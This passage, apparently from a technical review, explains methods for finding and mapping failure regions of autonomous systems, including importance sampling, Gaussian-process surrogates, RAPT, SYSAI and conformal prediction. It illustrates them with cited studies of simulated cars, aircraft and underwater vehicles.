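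The spacecraft result also depends on how the difference between failures is measured. The final states of the failing runs were up to 30% closer together than under random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many places but then kept hitting the same edge of the landscape. Part of the crowding may also come from the larger number of failures, since more points in the same space have closer neighbours. The study had no reference set of all the failures, so its closest measure of coverage is a count of filled cells.

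A search can fill nearly all of its archive and still miss a severe failure. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) ran MAP-Elites on an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew. Raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not reduce the severity of the worst uncovered cell, and at 96% coverage the worst one left still had 62% of the maximum severity. They proved that the share of cells covered cannot by itself bound the severity of the worst uncovered cell. As with a finite grid of tests, a worst-case bound requires a Lipschitz constant.

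### Comparisons from 2026

More recent studies often report coverage beside the number of failures, usually by grouping similar failures into clusters. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, compared ways of saving time on a slow, realistic driving simulator. One used a surrogate model to predict the score and skipped the simulator when the prediction seemed reliable. Their own tool, SimFusion, predicts whether a fast, crude simulator would give the same verdict as the slow one, and uses the fast one if so. All the methods used NSGA-II, and the researchers checked every reported failure in the slow simulator. The table gives the average number of failures per run and the share of failure clusters covered:

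| Driving task | Slow simulator only | With surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | 76 failures, 60% | 164 failures, 11% | 247 failures, 94% |
| Another car cutting in | 129 failures, 83% | 88 failures, 17% | 177 failures, 100% |
| Changing lanes on a motorway | 16 failures, 77% | 37 failures, 55% | 44 failures, 88% |

In the braking task, the surrogate more than doubled the number of failures found but covered less than a fifth as many clusters. SimFusion increased both, so finding more failures need not mean finding fewer kinds. The clusters came from the pooled failures of all the methods, so 100% coverage means only that a method found every kind of failure that any of them found. The study also had no random search for comparison. When the researchers reran a sample of braking tests that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% failed in the slow one.

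*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) compares a search that has a diversity objective with random sampling on five applications. Both covered 78% of failure clusters on average, but the search found many more failures. On one application, random sampling covered 65% of the clusters and the search covered 50%. Guided search did better here than in the parking study, but it only matched random sampling on average coverage.

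Coverage of the operating space can also be a misleading measure of how thorough a search is. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) compared random, genetic and systematic testing on the same grid of 5,075 cells. Methods that covered similar shares of the cells could still trigger different kinds of failure, partly because one cell can contain several kinds.

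### Learning from failures during training

A controller that learns by trial and error fails thousands of times during training. Testers can use the record of that training to build a *failure predictor*, a network that estimates the chance of failure from the starting conditions. They then draw many possible scenarios, which takes almost no compute, and simulate only the one with the highest predicted risk.

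*Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) tried this on a simulated car that had learned to brake for an obstacle on a road with a slippery patch. Over ten searches, random testing needed an average of 30,298 runs to find a failure, while the failure predictor needed 24. A second model, which learned the distribution of past failures and generated new scenarios from it, needed 6. At the average rate for random testing, a tester who ran 15,000 tests, as many as the controller had training episodes, would have about a 61% chance of seeing no failure.

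The gain is enormous, but it measures only the time to the next failure. All ten failures could have come from one region.

The method also assumes that the finished controller fails where its earlier versions did. Vardhan and Sztipanovits found that the predictor's quality varied widely between training processes, because controllers do not improve steadily and old failures may not predict new ones well. Further training can create failures in conditions that an earlier version handled, as TaxiNet's extra training on the runway crossing did. The earlier version's record would contain few examples of such failures.

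The original predictor also did not learn from failures found during testing. The second model can learn from them, and testers can add examples from experts or real accidents, but this widens the search only to regions someone already knows about. Running some tests purely at random helps guard against missing other regions, but random tests can easily miss small ones.

Humeniuk and Khomh instead train a network to compress test scenarios, many of them hard ones, into a smaller space and run an evolutionary search there. On a drone and a lane-keeping system, this search found 3 to 4.6 times as many failures as the methods they compared it with. Scenarios unlike any in the training set may be hard to reach in this space, so here too the count alone does not show that the search found all the failures.

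### When a good estimate omits a region

Rare-event methods aim for the total probability of failure, including when it is far too small for ordinary random testing. Importance sampling estimates it by drawing scenarios from a distribution q that favours suspected failures, then reweighting the results to match p, the distribution that describes normal use:

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × I(xᵢ)

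I(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails in the i-th scenario and 0 otherwise. A failure in a scenario that q makes a thousand times more common than normal has a weight of 1/1000.

The tester still has to choose q, and the *cross-entropy method* does so in rounds. It draws a batch of scenarios, keeps the worst tenth, fits a new distribution to them and draws again, until failures are common. If the worst tenth comes equally from the two toy holes, a single bell curve fitted to them is centred midway between the holes, where the car passes the test. A mixture of several bell curves can represent both holes, but only if the early batches include low scores near each.

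*Neural bridge sampling* builds a chain of distributions from everyday scenarios to failing ones, each giving slightly more weight to low scores than the last. The sampler moves scenarios along the chain in small random steps guided by gradients. A neural network reshapes the space so that neighbouring distributions overlap. The tester estimates the ratio between each pair of neighbours and multiplies the results, so six ratios of one-tenth give a failure probability of one in a million. Both methods need a score that falls gradually towards failure. If the score drops only at the edge of a hole, the early stages don't move scenarios towards it, and the estimate may miss it.

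Suppose a car has two failure regions, A with a probability of 8 in 100,000 and B with 2 in 100,000, so its total failure probability is 10 in 100,000. A tester who knows only about A chooses a q that never produces a scenario in B. With more tests, the estimate converges to 8 in 100,000. If half of 1,000 draws land in A, with the same relative frequencies there as in normal use, the standard error is only about 0.25 in 100,000, so the estimate is about eight standard errors too low. Omitting a failure region always biases the estimate downwards, because failures that are never sampled add nothing to the sum.

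*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard remedy, which is to draw some scenarios from p as well. If half of the draws come from p, no scenario can count for more than two failures, and the estimate is correct on average. But B then turns up only once in 100,000 draws. If many testers each make 1,000 draws, 99% of them never see B and still report about 8. The other 1% see it, usually once, and report about 208. The average over all the testers is 10, but that doesn't help a tester who has only one estimate.

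Dietrich and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the failure probability that allows for such misses. With 1,000 draws split evenly and 95% confidence, the limit in this example is about 1.7%, even for a tester who estimates the probability at 0.008%. By the rule of three, 1,000 ordinary random tests without a failure would give a limit of 0.3%.

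## How can failure boundaries be mapped with a limited number of tests?

The searches in the last section run most of their tests where the system does worst. A tester who wants a map needs tests at the edges of the failure regions, which take up little space. If we cut the toy square into 10,000 cells, each 0.01 wide, the edge of the hole passes through only about 40 of them. Testing all 10,000 cells would locate the edge to within a cell, but so would testing those 40 and their neighbours, if the tester knew where they were.

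Testers don't know this in advance, so they guess from the tests they have and correct the guess as results come in:

1. Run a few scenarios spread over the operating space.
2. Fit a *surrogate model*, a cheap statistical model that predicts the score in untested scenarios.
3. Rate many untested scenarios by how much a test there would teach about the boundary.
4. Run the highest-rated scenario, add the result to the data and go back to step 2.

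In *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes*, Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) describe a loop like this as the framework of most, if not all, work on *level-set estimation*, the task of learning where a function crosses a threshold. The methods differ mainly in the surrogate model and the rating.

### Predicting scores with a Gaussian process

The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*. For each scenario, it predicts a score (the mean) and estimates how far off that prediction may be (the standard deviation, or sd).

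The tester has to make some assumptions before running anything. Suppose she assumes that scores average 0.5 with an sd of 0.3, and that nearby scenarios have similar scores. The *length scale*, ℓ, determines what counts as nearby. In a common version of the model, the correlation between the scores of two scenarios a distance d apart is

c = exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

If she then runs one test and the score is 1, the prediction at a distance d from that test becomes

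mean = 0.5 + c × (1 − 0.5)

sd = 0.3 × √(1 − c²)

The table gives the mean and sd for two choices of length scale:

| Distance from the test | ℓ = 0.1 | ℓ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 ± 0.14 | 1.00 ± 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 ± 0.24 | 0.99 ± 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 ± 0.30 | 0.96 ± 0.12 |

With the short length scale, she learns almost nothing from the test about a scenario 0.2 away, while with the long one she would be fairly sure that the scenario passes. The test result is the same in both columns, so all of the extra confidence comes from the assumed length scale.

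With many tests, the model combines all the results and accounts for any random variation between runs. Testers usually use software to find the length scale that makes the results so far most probable.

The standard deviation depends on the distance but not on the score, and this remains true with more tests as long as the length scale stays fixed. A tester can therefore calculate how much a test would reduce the uncertainty anywhere on the surface before running it.

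### Choosing the next scenario

A simple rating for level-set estimation is the *straddle rule*:

score = 1.96 × sd(x) − |mean(x) − threshold|

The straddle score favours scenarios whose predictions are uncertain or close to the threshold. It uses the number 1.96 because 95% of the area under a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The score is positive when the threshold falls inside the prediction's 95% range, which means the prediction is still too uncertain to show whether the scenario passes.

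Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the tester can run one of three scenarios:

| Scenario | Mean | sd | Straddle score | Predicted chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.6% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 9% |
| C | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 42% |

Scenario A is close to the threshold, but the model already predicts a pass with little uncertainty. B ranks just above C because its predicted result is very uncertain, even though it will probably pass by a wide margin.

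Other ratings can reverse that order. Winkelmann, Kohlhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios*, rated each scenario by 1 − 2|P − 0.5|, where P is the predicted chance of failure. This gives B 0.18 and C 0.84. Their method draws new tests at random in proportion to the rating, so it would test scenarios like C nearly five times as often as scenarios like B. This locates a boundary found by earlier tests more precisely, but it leaves fewer tests for scenarios like B, where there might be an undiscovered failure region.

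Zanette and colleagues proposed a way to rate possible tests for testers who mainly want to know where the system is safe. A test's rating is the amount by which it would enlarge the area counted as safe, averaged over its possible results. A scenario counts as safe if the model's predicted mean minus 1.96 standard deviations is above the threshold, which corresponds to 97.5% confidence. This rule treats wrongly passing a scenario as 39 times as bad as wrongly failing one.

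A method that uses only that rating can get stuck. If its initial assumptions put every scenario above the threshold, it may keep testing the highest-scoring scenarios and never look for a failure. Zanette and colleagues therefore added a minimum rating that grows with the standard deviation, so that the method eventually tests uncertain scenarios.

### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to find revealing scenarios in simulation before paying for field tests. The fullest account is Mullins's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (2018).

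An engineer first lists the parameters to vary, with their ranges, and decides how to score a mission. The scores describe results that an observer could see from outside, such as whether the vehicle reached its destination, hit anything or came home. RAPT then runs a batch of random scenarios and fits a surrogate to the scores. It generates a large set of random untested scenarios and runs the ones with the highest ratings. In the original version, the surrogate was a Gaussian process and the rating was

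rating = |slope of the mean|^g × sd^v

where g and v set the balance between steep places and uncertain ones. RAPT uses no threshold, because it looks for any abrupt change in behaviour and not only for the change from passing to failing.

Gaussian processes become slow when there are many tests, so Mullins also developed a version based on nearest neighbours. For each candidate scenario, it multiplies the variation in the nearest tested scenarios' scores by their average distance from the candidate. For categorical results, the variation is the share of neighbour pairs whose results differ. If four of the five nearest tests passed and one failed, four of the ten pairs differ, so the share is 0.4.

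After the last batch, RAPT groups runs with similar scores into performance modes and splits each mode into connected patches of the operating space. It then looks for pairs of runs that are close together but belong to different modes. The two runs in each pair lie on either side of a performance boundary, and the engineer can compare them to see what changed.

RAPT looks for steep slopes in the surrogate, which it fits across the tests, whereas the gradient search that did so badly on the toy square follows the slope of the real performance surface. Suppose a vehicle passes with a score of 1 in one scenario and fails with a score of 0 in another that is 0.04 away. The real slope is zero at both, so a gradient search would not move from either. A surrogate fitted to the two results has a slope of about 25 between them, and RAPT would put more tests there. RAPT also compares candidates from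 all over the operating space, so it can't get stuck in a local minimum, and it rates a steep place lower as tests there reduce the uncertainty.

RAPT still depends on its early tests. Both versions of the rating multiply two quantities, so if all the nearest tests had the same result, the rating is zero or close to it, however far away those tests are. RAPT therefore doesn't prioritize a hole in a large untested gap until a test lands in or near it. The straddle rule adds its two terms instead, so a large enough uncertainty alone can get a scenario tested. However, on an artificial surface with two parameters, RAPT began to spread its tests out again once it had covered the known boundaries.

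### What RAPT found

Mullins used artificial surfaces to measure the savings, since their boundaries are known exactly. One kind consists of flat plates at five different levels, with abrupt steps between them. The table gives the number of tests that each method needed to cover 90% of the boundaries:

| Parameters | Evenly spread tests | RAPT, Gaussian process | RAPT, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
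| 2 | 1,100 | 600 | 500 |
| 3 | 26,200 | 21,300 | 12,100 |

The nearest-neighbour version needed a little less than half as many tests as even spreading in both cases. But adding one parameter multiplied the number of tests by about 24 for both methods. In an earlier paper on RAPT, Mullins and colleagues acknowledged that their search doesn't solve the exponential growth in the number of tests, although it does better than a Latin hypercube.

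Parameters that have no effect cause a separate problem, because they increase the measured distance between similar scenarios. Mullins added up to ten of them to the three-parameter surface. With 10,000 tests, the nearest-neighbour search soon did no better than spreading the tests evenly. He then used a decision tree to estimate how much each parameter mattered and shrank the unimportant ones before measuring distances. With this correction, the share of tests that landed near a boundary fell by only about 15%, compared with about 90% without it.

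The largest experiment simulated an underwater mission with 18 parameters, including the start time, the positions of five obstacles and a forbidden area, and the time window for sending a transmission. The vehicle followed hand-written rules, not a learned policy, and its designers made its decisions imperfect so that different outcomes would be more evenly represented. Mullins submitted a million scenarios for each method and removed impossible ones, such as those with an obstacle on top of the recovery point. That left 883,000 runs for RAPT and 850,000 for even spreading.

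RAPT sampled the rare outcomes more often than even spreading did. The most common boundary separated missions that were safe but incomplete from those that were neither safe nor complete. RAPT gave this boundary 20% fewer samples than even spreading did, and gave each of the other boundaries at least 50% more. The average distance from a run to the nearest boundary fell by about 10%, which is a modest gain for so many simulations. Nobody knows the true boundaries of this mission, so we can't tell from the experiment what share of them RAPT found.

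The distances were also still large in practice. Mullins equates a normalised distance of 0.01 with shifting the start time by 27 minutes or a small obstacle by 457 m. Two runs on opposite sides of a boundary may therefore differ in several ways, and an engineer has to work out which difference changed the outcome.

In one pair of tests, the vehicle failed in both runs to find a way past some barriers and went to its transmission area. In the run with the longer transmission window, it stayed safe but did not finish its mission. The shorter window made it leave the barriers earlier, which saved enough fuel to finish the mission, but it then got stuck between the barriers and the forbidden area, ran low on fuel, and crossed the forbidden area to get home. An engineer would have been unlikely to guess this effect from the rules for avoiding obstacles.

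The last step, extracting boundaries from the runs, can miss some of the tests that lie near a boundary. In a trial on the three-parameter plates with 15,000 evenly spread tests, Mullins and colleagues grouped the runs by score and recovered 60.5% of the tests near a boundary, with no false alarms. An alternative method that kept the tests with the steepest slopes recovered 89.2%, but about one in six of the tests it reported was not near a boundary.

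### Modelling pass or fail directly

When tests give only a pass or a fail, *Gaussian-process classification* fits a Gaussian process to a hidden quantity and uses an S-shaped curve to convert that quantity into a probability of failure. The estimated failure boundary is where this probability is 50%.

In *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) tried this on a simulated car that comes round a bend and meets the back of a slow traffic jam. They varied the car's speed, the speed of the last vehicle in the jam, and the width of the car's radar beam. They ran 100 or 1,000 simulations, all chosen in advance, either at random or with a Latin hypercube.

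The two estimated boundaries were up to 4.5 units apart with 100 simulations from each design, and up to 1.25 units apart with 1,000. The model trained on the random set of 100 classified all ten of its held-back tests correctly, while the one trained on the Latin hypercube set misclassified one, at a point on the boundary.

These results are good, but the problem was easy. The car collided on one side of a single boundary and stopped in time on the other, so a smooth model suited it well. The closer agreement with 1,000 simulations is also weaker evidence than it appears, because both estimates came from the same kind of model with the same assumptions and could have missed the same small hole. Computation also limits the method, because fitting time grows with the cube of the number of tests, so ten times as many tests take roughly a thousand times as long to fit.

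### NASA's maps of a taxiing network

SYSAI, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, uses decision trees instead of one Gaussian process for the whole space. Each tree divides the operating space into blocks and fits a simple model inside each block, so the predictions can change quickly in one part of the space and slowly in another. SYSAI keeps many trees, updates them after every test, and uses the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty. It gives higher ratings to scenarios near the estimated safety boundary.

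In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues applied SYSAI to a neural network that, much like TaxiNet, steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They say SYSAI needs few tests, but not how many their maps required. Each map shows the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline during a run, for different values of two parameters.

One map showed how performance changed with the brightness and contrast of the camera image, using 1,500 images in each run. Performance was good near the normal settings and poor when the image was too bright, with a curved boundary between them. Limits set separately for brightness and contrast would therefore either include some failures or exclude some safe settings. One run failed because the engine ran out of fuel and the aircraft never moved, which had nothing to do with the camera. A tester who fitted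 the surrogate without looking at individual runs could easily have mistaken this for a small region where the network fails.

He and colleagues made another map to show how dirt on part of the lens affects steering. They placed a black square, ten pixels wide, at different positions in the image. In most positions it made little difference, but near the horizon and near the aircraft's front wheel it made the steering drastically worse. These small failure regions are easy to explain once mapped, because they presumably contain the features that the network uses.

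SYSAI also found that the aircraft usually succeeded from about 9 am to 1 pm and then failed much more often, as a shadow from the wing fell across the runway. Fremont and colleagues similarly found shadow failures in TaxiNet. He and colleagues say their tool can handle many parameters at once, but two-parameter maps are weak evidence for that.

### Searching for a blurred boundary in 29 dimensions

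In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) searched a much larger space to find which mistakes by a car's obstacle detector would be dangerous, and in which driving scenarios. Their method, MLCSHE, replaces the detector's output with made-up detections and simulates what the rest of the car does, so the result should still apply if developers retrain the detector.

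Seven parameters described the driving scenario, including the road, the weather and the time of day. Another 22 described the false detections, with 11 for each of two imaginary obstacles. A combination of parameter values was unsafe if the car came within 1.5 m of the vehicle in front.

MLCSHE is an evolutionary algorithm that works without a surrogate. It has two populations, one of driving scenarios and one of detector outputs. It rates a member of one population by combining it with several members of the other and running the simulations. Each population then evolves separately, so neither search has to cover all 29 parameters.

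Sharifi and colleagues also didn't assume a sharp line between safe and unsafe, because their simulator moved pedestrians at random and two similar combinations could have different outcomes. They defined the boundary as where the share of unsafe results among nearby combinations reaches a chosen limit (10% in the experiment). The method estimates this share from nearby tests, with a confidence interval, and rates a combination by how far the interval extends from the limit. Suppose the limit is 5%. If the unsafe share around a combination is 10% ± 5%, the interval extends to 15%, and the rating is (0.15 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.11. Lower ratings are better, and a combination with few tests around it rates poorly because its interval is wide.

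Each method ran 1,300 simulations, at about five minutes each, and the experiment was repeated ten times. The table shows the average number of distinct combinations each method found near the boundary. With a lower cut-off, a combination counts only if it is closer to the boundary and its closeness is more certain.

| Cut-off for "near" | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
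| 0.03 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 37 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 67 | 167 |
| 0.20 | 19 | 94 | 315 |

MLCSHE clearly did best at the looser cut-offs, but at 0.03 only the ordinary genetic algorithm found anything. Sharifi and colleagues suggest that the genetic algorithm had more evidence about one area because it concentrated its tests there.

None of the methods found anything at a cut-off of 0.01, because placing an unsafe share that close to 10% with 95% confidence takes more than 4,000 tests in one neighbourhood, over three times the whole budget. Even a cut-off of 0.05 takes about 160 tests per neighbourhood. MLCSHE found 40 combinations at that cut-off with 1,300 simulations, so the neighbourhoods must have overlapped heavily, with each test counting towards about five of them on average. The combinations therefore shouldn't be counted as separate failure regions.

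### Too many parameters

A test reduces uncertainty only for scenarios within about one length scale of it. With ten parameters and a length scale of 0.1, it would take at least 3.9 billion tests to have one that close to every scenario. With a length scale of 0.5, the minimum is about 400. So whether a surrogate can work with ten parameters depends mostly on how smoothly performance varies with each of them.

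Choosing tests near the boundary can still leave a very large number of cells to test. If each of ten parameters has ten levels, the space has ten billion cells, and a flat boundary straight across it passes through about a billion of them.

Winkelmann and colleagues tested surrogates on driving simulations with 5, 13, 15 and 20 parameters. They compared Gaussian processes, networks of Gaussian processes, collections of decision trees, and neural networks that predict their own uncertainty. Each model received up to 10,000 tests in ten rounds, and the researchers repeated every experiment 50 times.

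The choice of tests affected how well the dangerous scenarios were predicted more than the choice of model did. The worst model with targeted tests often predicted these scenarios better than the best model with evenly spread tests. Accuracy also seemed to depend more on how complicated the system's behaviour was than on the number of parameters, which fits the calculation above.

Their results for the rarest failures are less encouraging. In a parking task with 20 parameters, only about ten of 10,000 evenly spread tests ended in dangerous crashes. With targeted tests, every type of model except the decision trees could pick out a group of scenarios that contained 90% of the dangerous ones. Dangerous scenarios were at least a hundred times as common in that group as in the whole space. If a million scenarios included 1,000 dangerous ones, a tester could find 900 of them by running at most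 9,000 scenarios.

Finding the last 100 failures could require testing nearly all of the remaining scenarios, because the models sometimes did no better than chance on the final 10%. These failures probably resemble the others least, and in a Swiss-cheese problem they are the ones a tester most needs to find.

### Noisy results

When the same scenario can pass on one run and fail on another, a surrogate may place a boundary where there is only random variation. Mullins and colleagues added navigation drift and changing currents to their underwater simulation, then ran each of 40,000 five-parameter scenarios ten times. In one scenario, three runs ended in three different performance modes.

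Running each scenario ten times takes a lot of computing, 400,000 simulations in all, but still gives little information about rare failures. If a scenario has a 1% chance of failure on each run, all ten runs will pass about 90% of the time.

They also blurred the boundaries of an artificial surface by increasing amounts. RAPT still found the right areas when the blur was slight, but its advantage shrank as the blur grew. At a standard deviation of 0.35, the performance modes overlapped everywhere and RAPT spread its tests as evenly as a method that ignored the results, which was reasonable because there was no longer a boundary to find. Mullins considers errors that can occur anywhere harder to handle than blurred edges, because a single odd result draws more tests to a place where performance does not change.

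Graded scores also help with mapping boundaries. As navigation drift increased, the boundaries between success and failure blurred until a classifier could separate the two sides no better than chance. Boundaries based on measurements such as the closest distance to a waypoint stayed as clear as before. They were also more informative. One pass-or-fail pair differed only in whether the vehicle brushed a forbidden area, while one graded pair differed in when the vehicle decided to go home.

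The opposite mistake is also possible. In one task that Winkelmann and colleagues simulated, a lane-keeping controller occasionally became unstable and drifted far from its path. The neural-network surrogate treated these rare events as noise and predicted a normal result with a wide margin of error. This prediction scored well on a standard measure of fit but was no use for predicting where the controller would fail.

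### Holes narrower than the length scale

The toy square shows how confidently a surrogate can miss a hole. Suppose the tester has only the nine tests from earlier, at the corners, midpoints and centre, which all score almost exactly 1. She uses a Gaussian process with the same starting assumptions as before, an average of 0.5 and an sd of 0.3. The table gives its prediction for the centre of the hole, at (0.7, 0.3), where the true score is 0:

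| Length scale | Predicted score | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 ± 0.05 | −0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 ± 0.30 | 0.58 |

With a length scale of 0.5, the threshold is nearly ten standard deviations below the prediction. The model therefore gives the car a chance of less than one in 10²² of failing there, and the straddle rule would choose a different point for the next test. With a length scale of 0.1, the nine tests provide almost no information about the point, so the rule gives it a high score.

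Fitting the length scale to the results makes the problem worse in this case, because nine identical scores are most probable under a very long length scale. The tester can choose a short one instead, but then she will need more tests. The next section discusses whether a model's confidence between its tests is ever justified.

A single length scale may also be wrong for the whole surface. Winkelmann and colleagues give the example of a vehicle cutting in front of an automated car. Reducing the gap between them from ten seconds to eight hardly matters, but reducing it from three seconds to one can matter a great deal. An ordinary Gaussian process treats a two-second difference the same everywhere. In 2017, Mullins and colleagues suggested investigating models with a varying length scale. SYSAI's separate blocks are one way to get a similar effect, but the tests inside a block still have to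 reveal that something changes there.

Overconfident predictions may also explain why adding a surrogate narrowed the range of failures found in the braking tests by Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues. If the surrogate wrongly predicted a pass throughout some region, the search would have skipped the slow simulator there and left the mistake uncorrected.

Choosing some tests at random, without using the surrogate model, also gives some protection here, although these tests can all miss a small hole. Once one of them lands in a hole, the surrogate can help choose the remaining tests to trace the hole's edge.

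## When can a tester draw conclusions about an untested scenario?

A *J-turn* is a stunt in which a driver reverses at speed, spins the car through 180° and continues forwards in the same direction of travel. An automated car might use one to escape a collision that braking can't prevent. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (November 2026), Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi tested G-Maneuver, a learned J-turn controller with a reported success rate of 90.11%. It completed the turn in 18.7% of 1,152 simulated trials under varied conditions, and in 16.9% it both completed the turn and had the car under control at the end.

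G-Maneuver's output is a schedule of five phases, from reversing to the final braking, with rules for when to switch between them. Its developers had refined it on dry asphalt from a single starting state. The new trials covered every combination of six factors:

- four kinds of weather
- four waiting times between placing the car in the simulator and starting the turn
- four reverse speeds at which the steering begins
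- three heading angles at which the car starts to counter-steer
- day or night
- three lengths of time for which the run continued after the turn.

A turn counted as complete if the heading changed by 170° to 190° while the controller was active. In 20 of the 215 trials that met this standard, the car was still rotating or sliding when the controller handed over, which left 195. The researchers' explanation is that feedback from one set of conditions had shaped the schedule, which didn't carry over to others.

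The 18.7% does not estimate how G-Maneuver would do on an ordinary wet road, though. The trials varied the reverse speed and heading angle, which are the controller's own switching points, so at most one trial in twelve could have used the schedule it had learned. A quarter of the trials also began half a second after the simulator placed the car, probably while it was still settling on its suspension, and all of those failed. With the best pair of switching points, 54 of 96 trials passed. Without the half-second starts, that becomes 54 of 72, or 75%, which is much closer to the original claim.

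Testers can also draw wrong conclusions inside a space they have sampled heavily. The researchers replayed an adaptive search on their results. It used 631 of the trials, tried every level of every factor, and found 181 of the 195 successes. The other 14 were in two combinations of speed and angle. The search had sampled 36 trials from one and 32 from the other, and all of them had failed, so a tester would naturally have concluded that those settings never work.

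A tester can draw conclusions about an untested scenario only by assuming something that connects it to what is known. The assumption may be that performance changes smoothly, that the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the tests, or that the equations describing the system are correct.

### Assuming smoothness

Suppose a tester of the toy car happens to run four tests around the hole, each 0.1 from its centre, and all four score 0.94. She fits a Gaussian process with the same starting assumptions as before (an average of 0.5 and an sd of 0.3) and a length scale of 0.2. At that length scale, two scenarios 0.05 apart have a correlation of about 0.97, so the model gives a hole of radius 0.05 almost no probability. It predicts a score of 0.99 ± 0.04 at the centre, 13 standard deviations from the threshold, but the true score there is 0.

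Interpolation is justified when the length scale, the distance over which performance changes appreciably, comes from a source other than the test results. Flight testers get theirs from aerodynamics, and engineers can calculate a limit on the slope for some small networks. A length scale fitted to the test results reflects only the variation in the tested scenarios. Holding back some tests to check the predictions will reveal a model that is wrong over wide areas, but it will miss a small region of failure unless one of those tests falls inside it.

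In *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tu, Suo and colleagues measured how much the smoothness assumption matters. Their tool, GUARD, uses a Gaussian process and the straddle rule to test a driving planner in traffic situations with five parameters each. It labels a scenario as a pass or a fail if the model gives that result a probability of at least 70%, and leaves the rest unknown. With 1,000 tests per situation, it labelled 94.3% of scenarios. Of those labelled as passes, 5.9% were failures.

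It labelled 58.9% of the failing scenarios as failures. The published averages imply that it labelled roughly another quarter as passes and left the rest unknown.

The researchers then tried six formulas for how correlation declines with distance. With the same number of tests, the share of failures found ranged from 21% to 63%, and the share of passes that were wrong ranged from 5.9% to 21%. The researchers could tell which formula worked best because they had already run a fine grid of scenarios for comparison. A tester without such a grid would have little basis for choosing among the six resulting maps.

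Drawing conclusions is even harder when the untested scenario changes a factor that never varied in the tests. Trials on dry asphalt contain no information about how quickly performance changes as the road gets wetter, so a fitted model's predictions for wet roads would depend entirely on the tester's assumption about that effect.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

*Conformal prediction* doesn't require performance to be smooth. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, used it as follows:

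1. Draw scenarios at random from the distribution of interest and run them.
2. Fit a surrogate model to half of the results.
3. Predict the scores in the other half and record the size of each error.
4. Sort these n errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it d.

The score of a new scenario from the same distribution will then lie within d of the surrogate's prediction with probability at least 1 − α. For example, if n is 100 and α is 5%, d is the 96th smallest error. The new scenario's error is equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks when added to the other errors, so it is among the lowest 96 with probability 96/101, or just over 95%. A bad surrogate makes d larger, but the guarantee still holds.

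In the toy square, suppose the surrogate predicts a perfect score of 1 everywhere and α is 1%. With a very large number of tests, d settles at about 0.41, because the error exceeds that value in exactly 1% of the square. A random scenario therefore scores at least 0.59 with 99% probability. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so under this guarantee the tester can call the whole square safe at the 99% level.

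That statement is true even though the car fails everywhere in the hole. The hole covers 0.79% of the square, less than the 1% that the guarantee doesn't cover, so running more tests at the same α won't reveal the problem. Fan and colleagues distinguish this kind of guarantee, which averages over scenarios, from one that holds for each scenario. The second kind is much stronger, and they note that it is hard to obtain without assumptions about the distribution.

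Lowering α to 0.5% would raise d to 0.64. The lower limit would then be 0.36, and the tester could no longer call the square safe. But a smaller α requires more data, because the method needs at least 1/α − 1 held-back tests, which is 99 for an α of 1% and 999,999 for one in a million. The rule of three gives numbers of the same order of magnitude.

Like the rule of three, the guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the tests. G-Maneuver's 90.11% may have been quite accurate for dry asphalt and one starting state.

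### Safe, unsafe and unknown regions

A tester can make the guarantee more local by dividing up the operating space. Fan and colleagues' algorithm classifies a region as safe if the lowest prediction in it, minus d, is above the threshold, and as unsafe if the highest prediction plus d is below the threshold. Otherwise it splits the region, runs new tests in each part and repeats the calculation. Parts that are still undecided at a minimum size stay unknown.

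The result depends on the size of the starting region. With α at 1%, this algorithm would label the whole toy square safe and never split it. If the tester first cut the square into quarters, the hole would fill 3.1% of one quarter, so the algorithm would leave that quarter undecided and keep splitting around the hole.

Fan and colleagues set α to 5% and ran 100 simulations per region in most of their examples:

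| Simulated task | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak car rocking its way up a hill | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Lane keeping, settling into the lane | 77.2% | 22.0% | 0.8% |
| F-16 holding level flight | 67.2% | 32.8% | 0% |
| F-16 pulling up | 43.5% | 56.1% | 0.4% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 3.9% | 96.1% | 0% |

Little remains unknown, partly because the researchers labelled a minimum-size region unsafe if they found any failure in it. The hill-climbing map has only two parameters, but its 364 regions took at least 36,400 simulations. Up to 5% of the scenarios in each region labelled safe may still fail.

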